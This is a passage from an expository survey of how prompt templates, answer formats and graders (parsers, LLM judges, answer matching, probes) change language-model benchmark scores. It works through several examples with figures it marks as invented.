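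In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, they first compared the probabilities of the options, as Sclar and colleagues had done. They then let the models write their answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each answer matched the reference.

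The largest change was for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. When Hua and colleagues compared option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge graded its written answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing, so the probabilities were apparently useless with some templates, even though the model could write the right answer.

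The table shows how consistently the models ranked across templates, where 1 means the models ranked in the same order under every template. The last column comes from a separate check in which three people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, probabilities or rules | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates |
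|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

One exception is ARC-Challenge, where Qwen-2 was already fairly stable with option probabilities. Another is MATH, where the rules did as well as the judge because they recognised equivalent mathematical expressions. On GPQA, the judge improved the consistency of rankings only to 0.50. This figure covers just four models, and small differences in accuracy can easily reorder models with similar scores.

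In the multiple-choice experiments, Hua and colleagues replaced option probabilities with written answers and, at the same time, replaced a fixed rule with a judge. The earlier comparison of first tokens and written answers showed that a model can write a different option from the one with the most probable letter. Letting the model write its answer may therefore explain much of the improvement, and a good parser might have done nearly as well as the judge.

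The results from Hua and colleagues also do not show that the spreads in the 2023 study were artefacts. Most of the models in that study were base models, while Hua and colleagues tested models trained to follow instructions. They repeated the comparison with an older chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8. Newer training alone is therefore unlikely to explain the stability they found, but a base model that has to copy the pattern of its examples may still be more sensitive to layout.

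A scoring program can also make a model look more stable than it is. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a test in which the scorer rebuilt each multiple-choice prompt from the original question, discarding the researchers' changes. On TruthfulQA, none of the format changes reached the model. A standard deviation near zero across formats is evidence of stability only if the researchers have checked the prompts the model received.

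### Answers that really change

A lenient judge can accept "wolfram" for "tungsten" or find an answer inside a code fence, but it will still mark "tin" wrong if the model's answer changed from "tungsten". Hua and colleagues' human check found some real changes. Gemma-2's total accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely varied across templates, but the model answered 14% of the questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA, the figure was 48%. A question counts if just one of its 12 answers differs, so the 48% does not mean that half of the GPQA answers were unstable.

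Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, compared models' answers to the same questions in eight layouts that differed only in spaces and capitals. The models chose the most likely token at every step. When asked directly about true-or-false factual statements, GPT-4o gave different answers in different layouts for 6% of the items, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so for 10%. GPT-4o's rate fell to zero with a few examples in the prompt, but it was 13% on arithmetic problems that the model solved step by step without examples. A set of legal questions produced the highest rate of inconsistency in the study.

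Two of the three people who took the same true-or-false test were inconsistent on at most 1.3% of items. The third was inconsistent on 16.3%, but was even less consistent when the layout never changed, which suggests lapses of attention. Some of GPT-4o's inconsistency may likewise come from variation between runs, since commercial services do not always return identical output for identical input.

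The SimpleQA results are the most relevant to factual recall, but they provide little evidence about format constraints because none of Hua and colleagues' 12 prompts for that benchmark asked for one word, a letter or JSON. The prompts only added a sentence such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question" or added nothing. Some format effects also remain with a fair grader. Lee and colleagues gave credit for right answers in broken formats and still found lower accuracy when prompts requested structure.

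### The preferences of judge models

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also the systems that researchers want to test. If a model used as a judge favours certain formats, it could replace one measurement artefact with another.

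*Judging the Judges* (2026) had five models choose between pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Four strongly favoured Markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human reviewers chose it 57% of the time on average. Judges can also favour longer answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter one is better.

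Both tests involve choosing the better of two responses. Checking a short factual answer against a reference depends less on taste, and Hua and colleagues told their judge to ignore explanations. The judge agreed closely with the human graders on most benchmarks. On SimpleQA, kappa was 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but the human graders agreed with one another about as often as the judge agreed with them, so the questions may be hard to grade.

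According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that rely only on a reference answer tend to mark down correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several judges does not help if they all make this mistake. Judges can also be too lenient. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's o3 accepted partially correct sets of solutions that stricter programs rejected. If freeform answers tend to list several possibilities and one-word answers cannot, lenient grading would look like an advantage of the freeform format.

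A simple test is to put the same answer into each format by hand and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Any change must come from the judge, because no model has answered the question again.

### Separating a broken format from a wrong answer

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, distinguish two kinds of accuracy. *Systematic* accuracy counts an answer only if it is right and in the required format. *True* accuracy counts every right answer, whatever its format. Measuring true accuracy normally requires a person or a good judge to read the responses that broke the format, so Do and colleagues propose an estimate:

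$$\text{estimated true accuracy} = \frac{\text{systematic accuracy}}{\text{share of responses that follow the format}}$$

Suppose 60 out of 100 responses follow the format, and 45 of those are right. Systematic accuracy is 45 / 100 = 45%, and the estimate is 45 / 60 = 75%. The estimate assumes that the other 40 responses are right just as often. If only 10 of them are right, true accuracy is 55%. Without that assumption, true accuracy could be anywhere from 45% (if none of the 40 are right) to 85% (if all are).

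Models may break the format more often on hard questions, for example by explaining their doubts instead of giving a letter. Dividing accuracy by the parse rate would then give too high an estimate. For Phi-4's JSON responses, the estimate is too low. Dividing its accuracy of 0.7% by its parse rate of 2.8% gives 25%, far below its accuracy with other wrappers, so the few responses that the program could read were evidently not typical. Phi-4's true accuracy across all its JSON responses could be anywhere from 0.7% to 97.9%, so the score is almost no help in judging whether the answers were right.

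Do and colleagues warn that their estimate is unreliable when too few responses follow the format, and 78.3% of their results passed their reliability test. One of their most striking results still looks doubtful. Mistral-7B's estimated accuracy averaged 58.7% when it had to give an option's letter and 4.2% when it had to give the option's text. Guessing would score at least 25%, so the lower figure can hardly measure knowledge. It may be so low because the formula sets the estimate to zero when no response follows the format, even though the true accuracy is then unknown.

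Other ways of handling missing answers also have problems. *ABCD* (2026) chooses an answer at random when a model does not give one, so the model gets some credit for not answering. Leaving out unreadable responses gives the same result as Do and colleagues' estimate and relies on the same assumption. Keeping the outcomes separate is more informative. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) records whether each response was correct, contained a wrong answer, had no extractable answer, or never arrived because of a timeout or crash. It still counts the last two as incorrect in its accuracy figures, but readers can see how much they contribute.

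### When a broken format should count

Whether a formatting mistake should count as an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Nguyen and colleagues mark an answer wrong if it has a code fence. This rule suits a test of whether software can use the output, but not a test of factual knowledge. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues consider it important that a model can follow a format, but say that this ability should not distort measurements of knowledge.

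Mistaking a failure to follow the answer format for a lack of knowledge can lead researchers to wrong conclusions. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. It scored 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the answers' text and 26.5% when it had to choose among lettered options. They concluded from the model's output that it was failing to follow the lettered format. They write that if that format had been standard, researchers might have blamed the model's training data and wasted a lot of time trying to fix it.

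Suppose a prompt asks a model to name the metal with the symbol W and answer in JSON. The same response can deserve different grades in the two kinds of test.

| Response | Test of usable output | Test of factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct JSON in a code fence | Wrong, unless the software removes fences | Right |
| "Tungsten", without JSON | Wrong | Right |
| Valid JSON containing "tin" | Wrong | Wrong |
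| "Either tin or tungsten" | Wrong | Wrong, because the model has not chosen |
| Reasoning that stops at the token limit | Wrong | No answer, so the tester should raise the limit and try again |

Yu and colleagues go further and call it unreasonable to count an irrelevant response as an error in a test of knowledge. That seems too generous as a general rule, because a model could then improve its score by changing the subject whenever it did not know the answer. The tester could instead repeat the question without requiring the format. If the model then answers correctly, the format was probably the obstacle. If it changes the subject again, there is no reason to give it credit.

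With lettered options, a model can also give a letter and a word that disagree. If the correct answer is option B, tungsten, and a model answers "C. Tungsten", a program that reads only the letter will mark it wrong, while a lenient judge may mark it right. For a test of chemistry, the word is better evidence than the letter, because the model named the correct metal but matched it to the wrong letter.

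## Telling a format effect from missing knowledge

Suppose a model names the right metal in a freeform answer and the wrong one in JSON, and a fair grader confirms both results. Whether the model knows the fact depends on the standard for knowing. A tester can require a right answer in one chosen format, in at least one of several formats, or in all of them. The table applies each standard to five questions, with invented results.

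| Question | Freeform | One word | Letter | JSON | Some format | Every format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal with the symbol W | Right | Right | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| Capital of Australia | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Yes | No |
| British monarch when chemists first isolated tungsten | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | No |
| Capital of Palau | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Yes | No |
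| Year of Palau's independence | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No | No |
| Score | 60% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20% |

Most benchmarks use a single format, and here the score could be anywhere from 20% to 60% depending on which one was used. The model scores 60% with both freeform and lettered answers, but each format gets one question right that the other gets wrong. The model may have needed room to reason about the monarch, and may have recognised the capital of Palau only when it saw the name.

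A model that answers correctly in one format may have guessed. If the tester asks a four-option question with the options in four different orders, a model that knows nothing and guesses afresh each time has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of being right at least once. So if the tester accepts a right answer in any format, each added format makes a guessing model more likely to pass.

Requiring a right answer in every format has the opposite fault of undercounting what a model knows. If a model knows a fact but slips 5% of the time in each format, independently, it will be right in all of four formats 81% of the time and in all of ten only 60% of the time. The result also depends on which formats are included. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave four model families multiple-choice questions with fixed answers and measured the share of prompt variants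 that produced the most common answer. It averaged 0.94 when they paraphrased the instruction, 0.87 when they changed the layout and 0.49 when they reordered the options. The last figure would be misleadingly low if they compared letters rather than the options behind them, since a model that always chose tungsten would seem inconsistent when tungsten's letter changed. If the figure is accurate, a standard that includes reordering would count many facts as unknown that these models can otherwise give reliably.

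### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists separate *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work and includes prompt format and output constraints among the factors that affect a language model's performance.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing knowledge of language on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. A model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can read the two probabilities directly, or can quote the phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. The prompt also requires the model to interpret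 a question about language and report the result. Direct measurement generally did as well as prompting or better, and the methods agreed less as the prompt became less like ordinary next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on such a prompt is not conclusive evidence of missing knowledge.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the term *task demands* from child psychology for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The test could require a model to write the coat's price, or only to give the correct $1.50 a higher probability than the tempting $3. They compared writing an answer with choosing one on two kinds of reasoning,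 and prompting with direct measurement of probabilities on word prediction and grammar. The gap between the more and less demanding methods tended to be smaller for larger models, significantly so in three of the four domains. A demanding format can therefore exaggerate how much more a large model knows than a small one.

Hu and Frank argue that a test with fewer demands is a purer measure, not a more lenient one. This is more convincing for grammar than for facts, because choosing "tungsten" over "titanium" takes less knowledge than recalling "tungsten". Direct measurement also works best when it compares two continuations of the same text, as it does here, because a preference for full sentences then affects both about equally.

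Newer models can still get a problem right in one presentation and wrong in another. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents each ordering problem in two ways and records whether a model gets both right, both wrong or only one right. On the longest chains of "front" and "behind" relations, GPT-5 was 76.0% accurate in the original presentation, but its results matched across presentations for only 67.0% of pairs. These are reasoning problems, so the gap may not be the same size for factual recall. The paper also found that agreement can increase in weak models because they give the same wrong answer twice, so consistency has to be interpreted alongside accuracy.

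The distinction can also be used to explain away any failure, because there are so many reasons a competent model might fail. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper, lists extra task demands, computational limits and interference between mechanisms. A claim that a model knows something it failed to say therefore needs positive evidence, such as a condition in which the model does better than chance.

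### Errors that a rewording corrects

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* looks for this kind of evidence by re-asking TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. The researchers varied the wording of the question (up to 30 paraphrases), the instruction (three ways of asking for only a short answer) and the decoding settings (five). If any variant produced the right answer, they called the error a *semantic illusion*. If none did, they called it a *confabulation*, unless the model had expressed uncertainty at least once. They then repeated the labelling with a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

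| What happened across the variants | Short-answer instructions only | "I don't know" also invited |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Never right, never uncertain | 36% | 4% |

The paper attributes the errors in the top row to the model inconsistently applying knowledge it can access. If so, nearly two thirds of the errors were not due to missing knowledge. But for half of these questions, Gemma answered no more than 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly (about five), and Llama no more than 13% (about four).

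Luck could account for some of this. If a model had a 5% chance of guessing an answer, it would be right at least once in 30 independent attempts with probability 79%, although it would average only 1.5 right answers. Real attempts resemble one another, which makes a lucky answer less likely, but some questions have few plausible answers, which makes one more likely. To check that the paraphrases contained no hints, the researchers confirmed that on average the paraphrases barely changed the probability of the right answer. This does not rule out luck, because a model whose answers vary among six record labels will sometimes name the right one however the question is worded.

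A stricter test would compare the right answer with the most common wrong one. If a model gives the right answer five times and spreads its other 25 attempts over 20 names, the right answer is probably its best candidate. If it instead gives one wrong name 20 times, it has the fact wrong, even though it sometimes gives the right answer.

The labels predict which errors are easier to fix. Using only the original questions, methods based on uncertainty estimates corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. This is evidence that the groups really differ, but it does not prove that the models knew the corrected facts. An error should be easier to reverse by any method, even by chance, when the right answer was almost as likely as the wrong one.

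Adding one instruction cut the share of confident, persistent errors from 36% to 4%. The prompt itself had a large effect, but the labelling rule magnifies it, because a single "I don't know" among many confident wrong answers moves a question to the middle row. None of the instructions gave the model room to reason, so a freeform prompt might have corrected more errors. The paper therefore treats its share of confabulations as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

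### When the template fails and the answer survives

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression and perturbation*, Wang and Bagci (2026) varied the answer format, which rewording does not change, while degrading the models. They applied seven kinds of damage to eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four kinds were random, such as adding noise to the weights. The other three were compression methods, which remove weights or store them less precisely so that a model needs fewer computing resources. The models did 16 tasks, including naming capital cities and answering science questions, in four formats.

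| Format | What counts as right | Rate of decline, template required | Rate of decline, right answer anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOOSE | The right candidate has the highest probability | 1 | 1 |
| ANSWER | The answer alone | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| JSON | An object with one answer field | 2.5 | 1.64 |
| TWICE | The answer, a comma and the answer again | 8 | 1.93 |

Each rate is a median under random damage, relative to CHOOSE, and is used as an exponent. If damage leaves a model with 80% of its original CHOOSE score, after correcting for guessing, it typically keeps 0.8^1.5, or 72%, of its score in ANSWER, 57% in JSON and 17% in TWICE. The TWICE figure rises to 65% when the grader accepts the right answer anywhere in the output, so most of the apparent loss in TWICE came from the template.

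Comparing individual questions supports the same conclusion. When a damaged model failed a question in the TWICE format, it still answered correctly in the ANSWER format in a median of 69% of cases. The reverse happened in only 1% to 4%. Random instability would have produced errors in both directions, so the imbalance suggests a format effect.

The damage also removed real knowledge. Among the capitals and science answers that the undamaged model got right, those that are rare in a large collection of training text tended to fail first in ANSWER, JSON and TWICE. The correlation between rarity and early failure was 0.40 in ANSWER but only 0.21 in TWICE, because a broken template causes errors on common and rare facts alike. This suggests that in undamaged models too, a loss concentrated among obscure facts is more likely to involve knowledge than one spread evenly across all facts.

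The reason TWICE is so fragile is less clear. JSON has more fixed tokens that must be exact, so one would expect it to break first. Wang and Bagci tested four preregistered explanations, each based on the undamaged model's confidence in the output it had to write. A *margin* here is the gap in log-probability between the right output and its most likely alternative.

| Measure in the undamaged model | Correlation with rate of decline | Models with the formats in the right order |
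|---|---|---|
| Margin of each decisive token | 0.46 | 3 of 7 |
| Answer margin, plus how much the format instruction raises the probability of the required output | 0.67 | 4 of 6 |
| Margin of the complete formatted output | 0.54 | 2 of 8 |
| Margin of the first answer in the output | 0.58 | 0 of 8 |

Only the measure that included the effect of the instruction met the threshold for partial success. Margins helped predict which tasks fail early, since a small drop is enough to put another answer ahead when the right answer's margin is small. But they did not explain why some formats fail sooner than others. In five of the eight models, the first copy of the answer in TWICE had a larger margin than the bare answer, yet TWICE failed sooner. Wang and Bagci conclude that the difficulty comes from producing the answer inside the template, for reasons still unknown.

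The 69% may not apply to undamaged models. In an earlier pilot, an undamaged Mistral-7B got only 25% of simple additions right when asked to write the answer twice. Wang and Bagci took this as an early sign that the format interferes with the calculation. But they later found that models could read "write the number twice" as a request to repeat a number from the sum, and reworded the instruction. The same misunderstanding may explain the pilot result.

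### Facts that a model encodes but does not write

Another approach avoids written answers and looks inside the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question *q*, a set Ω of pairs, each with a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *ã*, and a scoring method *S*:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

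This resembles an AUROC within a single question. *S* can be external, such as the probability of writing the answer or P(True), or internal. The internal method was a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations after a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer is right. If the internal score exceeds every external one, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference *hidden knowledge*.

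For example, they asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in three pairs when scored by the probability of writing it, in five when scored by P(True), and in all eight when scored by the probe.

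The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe's score was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method, with the difference ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. The best external method throughout was P(True), which asks the model to judge an answer instead of producing one. The model's output can therefore provide some of the knowledge that it fails to write in its answers.

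In 9% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, but when the researchers added the right answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. This result is less surprising when there are few distinct wrong answers. A random ranking would put the right answer first about 0.5% of the time against 200 wrong answers, but 20% of the time against four.

The probe is not a format-free standard of knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to other questions, so its success shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model can use it to answer. The activations also depend on the prompt, and the study used only one wording per question, although its definition of knowledge averages over all paraphrases. Internal and external measures can disagree, as they did when Ghosh and colleagues compared a classifier with stated confidence.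 And a probe requires access to activations, which companies rarely provide for closed models.

Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the samples whenever the model had not produced it raised accuracy to 32.0%. A user who does not already know the answer cannot add it, so for most purposes the model does not have that knowledge in a usable form.

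### A diagnostic sequence

None of these standards settles the matter alone, but a tester who sees a lower score in one format can narrow down the cause by checking things in order. Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 questions right in freeform and 120 in JSON. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

**Is the output readable?** The tester first reads the JSON responses that the grading program rejected. If ten of them contain the right answer inside a code fence, the JSON knowledge score rises to 130, and grading errors accounted for a third of the gap.

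To check whether a format changes answers beyond repeat-run noise, the tester runs each format twice with the same settings. Suppose 8% of answers differ in meaning between the two freeform runs and 10% between the two JSON runs, but 22% differ between freeform and JSON. The format is then probably changing some answers. If 26 answers go from right to wrong and only 6 from wrong to right, the imbalance suggests a real loss of accuracy, much like the one in TWICE. Equal numbers in both directions would suggest that the answers are unstable but no less accurate overall.

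The tester compares confidence scores on questions where the model gives the same answer in both formats. If token confidence in "tungsten" rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the format has changed the measurement, and the rise is not evidence that the model has learned or forgotten anything. The tester should still check whether AUROC has changed.

**Does another format recover the answer above chance?** Freeform has already recovered the 26 answers lost in JSON, but some of those may have been lucky, so the tester asks these questions again in freeform. If the model is right on 23 of the 26, missing knowledge is a poor explanation for most of the loss. That leaves 44 questions that were wrong in both formats. The tester might try these with four lettered options, where guessing alone would get about 11 right. If the model gets 24 right, and *k* is the number it truly recognises, then:

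$$k + \frac{44 - k}{4} = 24, \qquad k \approx 17$$

The model thus seems to recognise about 17 answers that it could not recall. This estimate assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options when it does not recognise the answer, so the estimate would be too high if some options were implausible. The other 27 or so facts may be missing from the model, or the model may store them in a way that none of these formats can elicit.

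## How benchmark designers control for answer format

Asking questions again in other formats can explain a score that looks wrong, but benchmark designers have to choose formats before they have any scores. They have four main strategies, which they can combine.

| Strategy | What it controls | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed, published template | Differences between research groups' prompts | The template may suit some models better than others |
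| Several formats, with an average or range | Dependence on any single format | More responses, and a debatable choice of formats |
| Free reasoning, then formatting | Loss of room to reason | More tokens, and a second step that may alter the answer |
| Free answers matched to a reference | Hints from answer options, and failures to follow a format | A matching model that needs checking, and questions that have one clear answer |

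### One fixed template

In 2024, published scores for two models on the ARC-Challenge science questions differed by source. A public leaderboard listed Llama2-13B at 59.4% and Llama3-8B at 60.2%, while the documentation for Llama 3 listed them at 67.6% and 78.6%. The leaderboard's scores came from comparing the probabilities of the answers' text, and the documentation's scores came from questions with lettered options.

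*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) specifies in detail how to run ten multiple-choice tests. Most prompts start with "Question:" and end with "Answer:", each option letter has a space before it, and the same five solved examples come before each question. It also fixes the random seed used to sample questions.

OLMES tests each model in two answer formats, once with lettered options and once by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option, and keeps the higher score. Using only one format would have misrepresented some models on ARC-Challenge. The eight weakest of 15 base models scored close to chance with letters but better than chance with text, while the strongest, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with text.

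If designers keep the higher of a model's two format scores, they may end up comparing models that have not done quite the same task, since one model's score may come from choosing a letter and another's from the probability of a phrase. Keeping the higher score also favours lucky results. If a model is equally good in both formats and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the higher score will be about 0.8 points too high on average.

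A fixed template makes results repeatable, but it can also favor one model every time the test is run. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between solved examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. OLMES always separates examples with two line breaks, which may not suit every model.

The OLMES standard covers base models and multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues left answer extraction, chat prompts and step-by-step reasoning for later work. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a later family of models, still followed OLMES but tested MMLU and some other benchmarks only with lettered options. This saved computation, and all the relevant models scored much higher with that format on those benchmarks.

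Many published results still omit the settings that a fixed template would supply. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template, temperature or token limit. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Answer format is only one possible reason, but nobody can rule it out without the template.

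### Several formats and what their range means

Sclar and colleagues recommended in 2023 that researchers report a range of scores over plausible formats. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued that the right summary depends on its purpose. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 175 paraphrased instructions for most tasks, and proposed three summaries:

- the *maximum* over all prompts, for a developer who will choose one prompt and keep it
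- the *average*, for judging how well a model copes with different wordings
- a *combined score*, which is the maximum multiplied by 1 minus the gap between the maximum and the average

On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a maximum score of 0.74 and an average of 0.17 across prompts. The difference is 0.57, so its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. It ranked joint first by maximum score, but a user who wrote an arbitrary prompt would probably have got poor results.

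Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of instructions rather than the answer format, but designers can use the same summaries for formats. The maximum needs the most care because the best of 200 noisy scores is usually too high. Mizrahi and colleagues used only 100 questions per prompt, and they advise developers to confirm the winning prompt on new questions. They also graded many tasks by exact string matching, so some prompts may have lowered scores by changing how models wrote their answers.

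Testing every question in every format is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost by testing a balanced sample of the combinations and estimating the rest. In the simplest version of their method, each template *i* has a number $\theta_i$ for how favourable it is, and each question *j* has a number $\beta_j$ for how hard it is:

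$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

On MMLU, one approach estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as much computation as testing two templates in full. A designer can then report the median as typical performance and the 5th percentile as the score an inexperienced user might get.

The formula assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder by the same amount on this scale. That is reasonable for punctuation, but less so for answer formats, which may add more difficulty to questions that need reasoning than to simple ones. The estimated average could then be about right even if the estimates for individual questions were badly wrong.

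Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on 15 models. Within a single MMLU subject, most models scored around 10 points higher on average with their best template than with their worst. The differences were much smaller after averaging over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template.

Part of the range in scores across formats comes from chance. Suppose five formats have the same true score, and noise gives each measured score an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The highest and lowest of five draws from a normal distribution differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average, so the expected range is 2.33 × 1.5 ≈ 3.5 points. A paper that reported this range as "a 3.5-point sensitivity to format" would be reporting only noise.

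| Number of equally good formats | Expected range with a standard error of 1.5 points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

The range grows with the number of formats, so ranges from studies that tried different numbers of formats are not directly comparable. This applies to any best-minus-worst measure, including Mehta's Format Sensitivity Index. The standard deviation across formats is a better summary because a tester can subtract the noise from it. If the five scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the estimated standard deviation of the true differences is $\sqrt{2.5^2 - 1.5^2} = 2$ points.

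The 1.5 points should include only noise that differs between formats. When every format uses the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together and does not widen the range. Running one format more than once is the simplest way to measure the remaining noise.

### Free answers

Designers can also avoid most format requirements by letting the model answer in its own words. This also removes the options, which can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right option without seeing the question.

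| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 83% | 50% |

These figures show that the options contain clues, but they don't show that models use those clues in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B still scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, more than twice the rate expected from guessing.

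In *answer matching*, the model is given only the question and writes a free-form answer. A second model, given the question and a reference answer, decides whether the response means the same thing as the reference. Chandak and colleagues tested this method on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to difficult mathematics problems, using a rule-based checker as the standard. They used Scott's pi, which has the same scale as kappa, to measure agreement with the checker.

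| Method | Agreement with the checker |
|---|---|
| Matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |

The reference answer evidently matters more than the size of the matching model. The 0.26 reflects a difference between two tasks rather than misgrading of the free answers. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option for a problem that it could not solve without options. This counts as an error only if the tester wanted to measure unaided answers.

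Mathematical answers are easy to match, so Chandak and colleagues also graded responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond by hand. Recent models used to match answers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Several models changed rank when free answers replaced multiple choice, and the evaluation cost no more.

The method needs questions with one clear answer. "Which of these metals is densest?" makes no sense without its answer options, so a designer has to rewrite or remove it. If many questions are removed, the remaining set may no longer represent the original benchmark. Chandak and colleagues also suggest listing several correct answers for each question, which would help a matcher accept "wolfram" as well as "tungsten".

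If the software needs a structured result, the model can reason freely first and format its answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues found that this recovered accuracy but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Designers who use this method should save the answer from before and after formatting, because any change in meaning between the two comes from the formatting step. Without the unformatted version, a tester could mistake a formatting error for missing knowledge.

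### A crossed experiment

None of these strategies shows how much each part of a format contributes. To find out, a designer can ask the same questions under several conditions that differ in one respect at a time. Some recent studies do part of this. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions of each question. *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, tests each model with and without a required reasoning field of two to four sentences.

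A fuller version for factual questions could make these comparisons:

| Compare | With | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Freeform | Freeform, repeated | Variation between runs |
| Freeform | JSON requested | The format request |
| JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced | The enforcement |
| Freeform | Options shown, answer in the model's own words | Seeing the options |
| Options shown, answer in the model's own words | Options shown, letter requested | Having to give a letter |
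| Strict parsing of the saved responses | Answer matching on the same responses | The grader |

This takes six sets of responses, or 3,000 responses for 500 questions. A designer can apply both graders to every condition without collecting new responses. With an open model, the designer can add a condition that enforces JSON without mentioning it in the prompt. The designer should keep the reasoning setting, token limit and JSON fields the same throughout unless testing one of them.

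### Comparing the same questions

Suppose a model gets 350 of 500 questions right in freeform (70%) and 330 right in JSON (66%). Of these, it gets 310 right in both formats, 40 only in freeform and 20 only in JSON. (All these counts are invented.)

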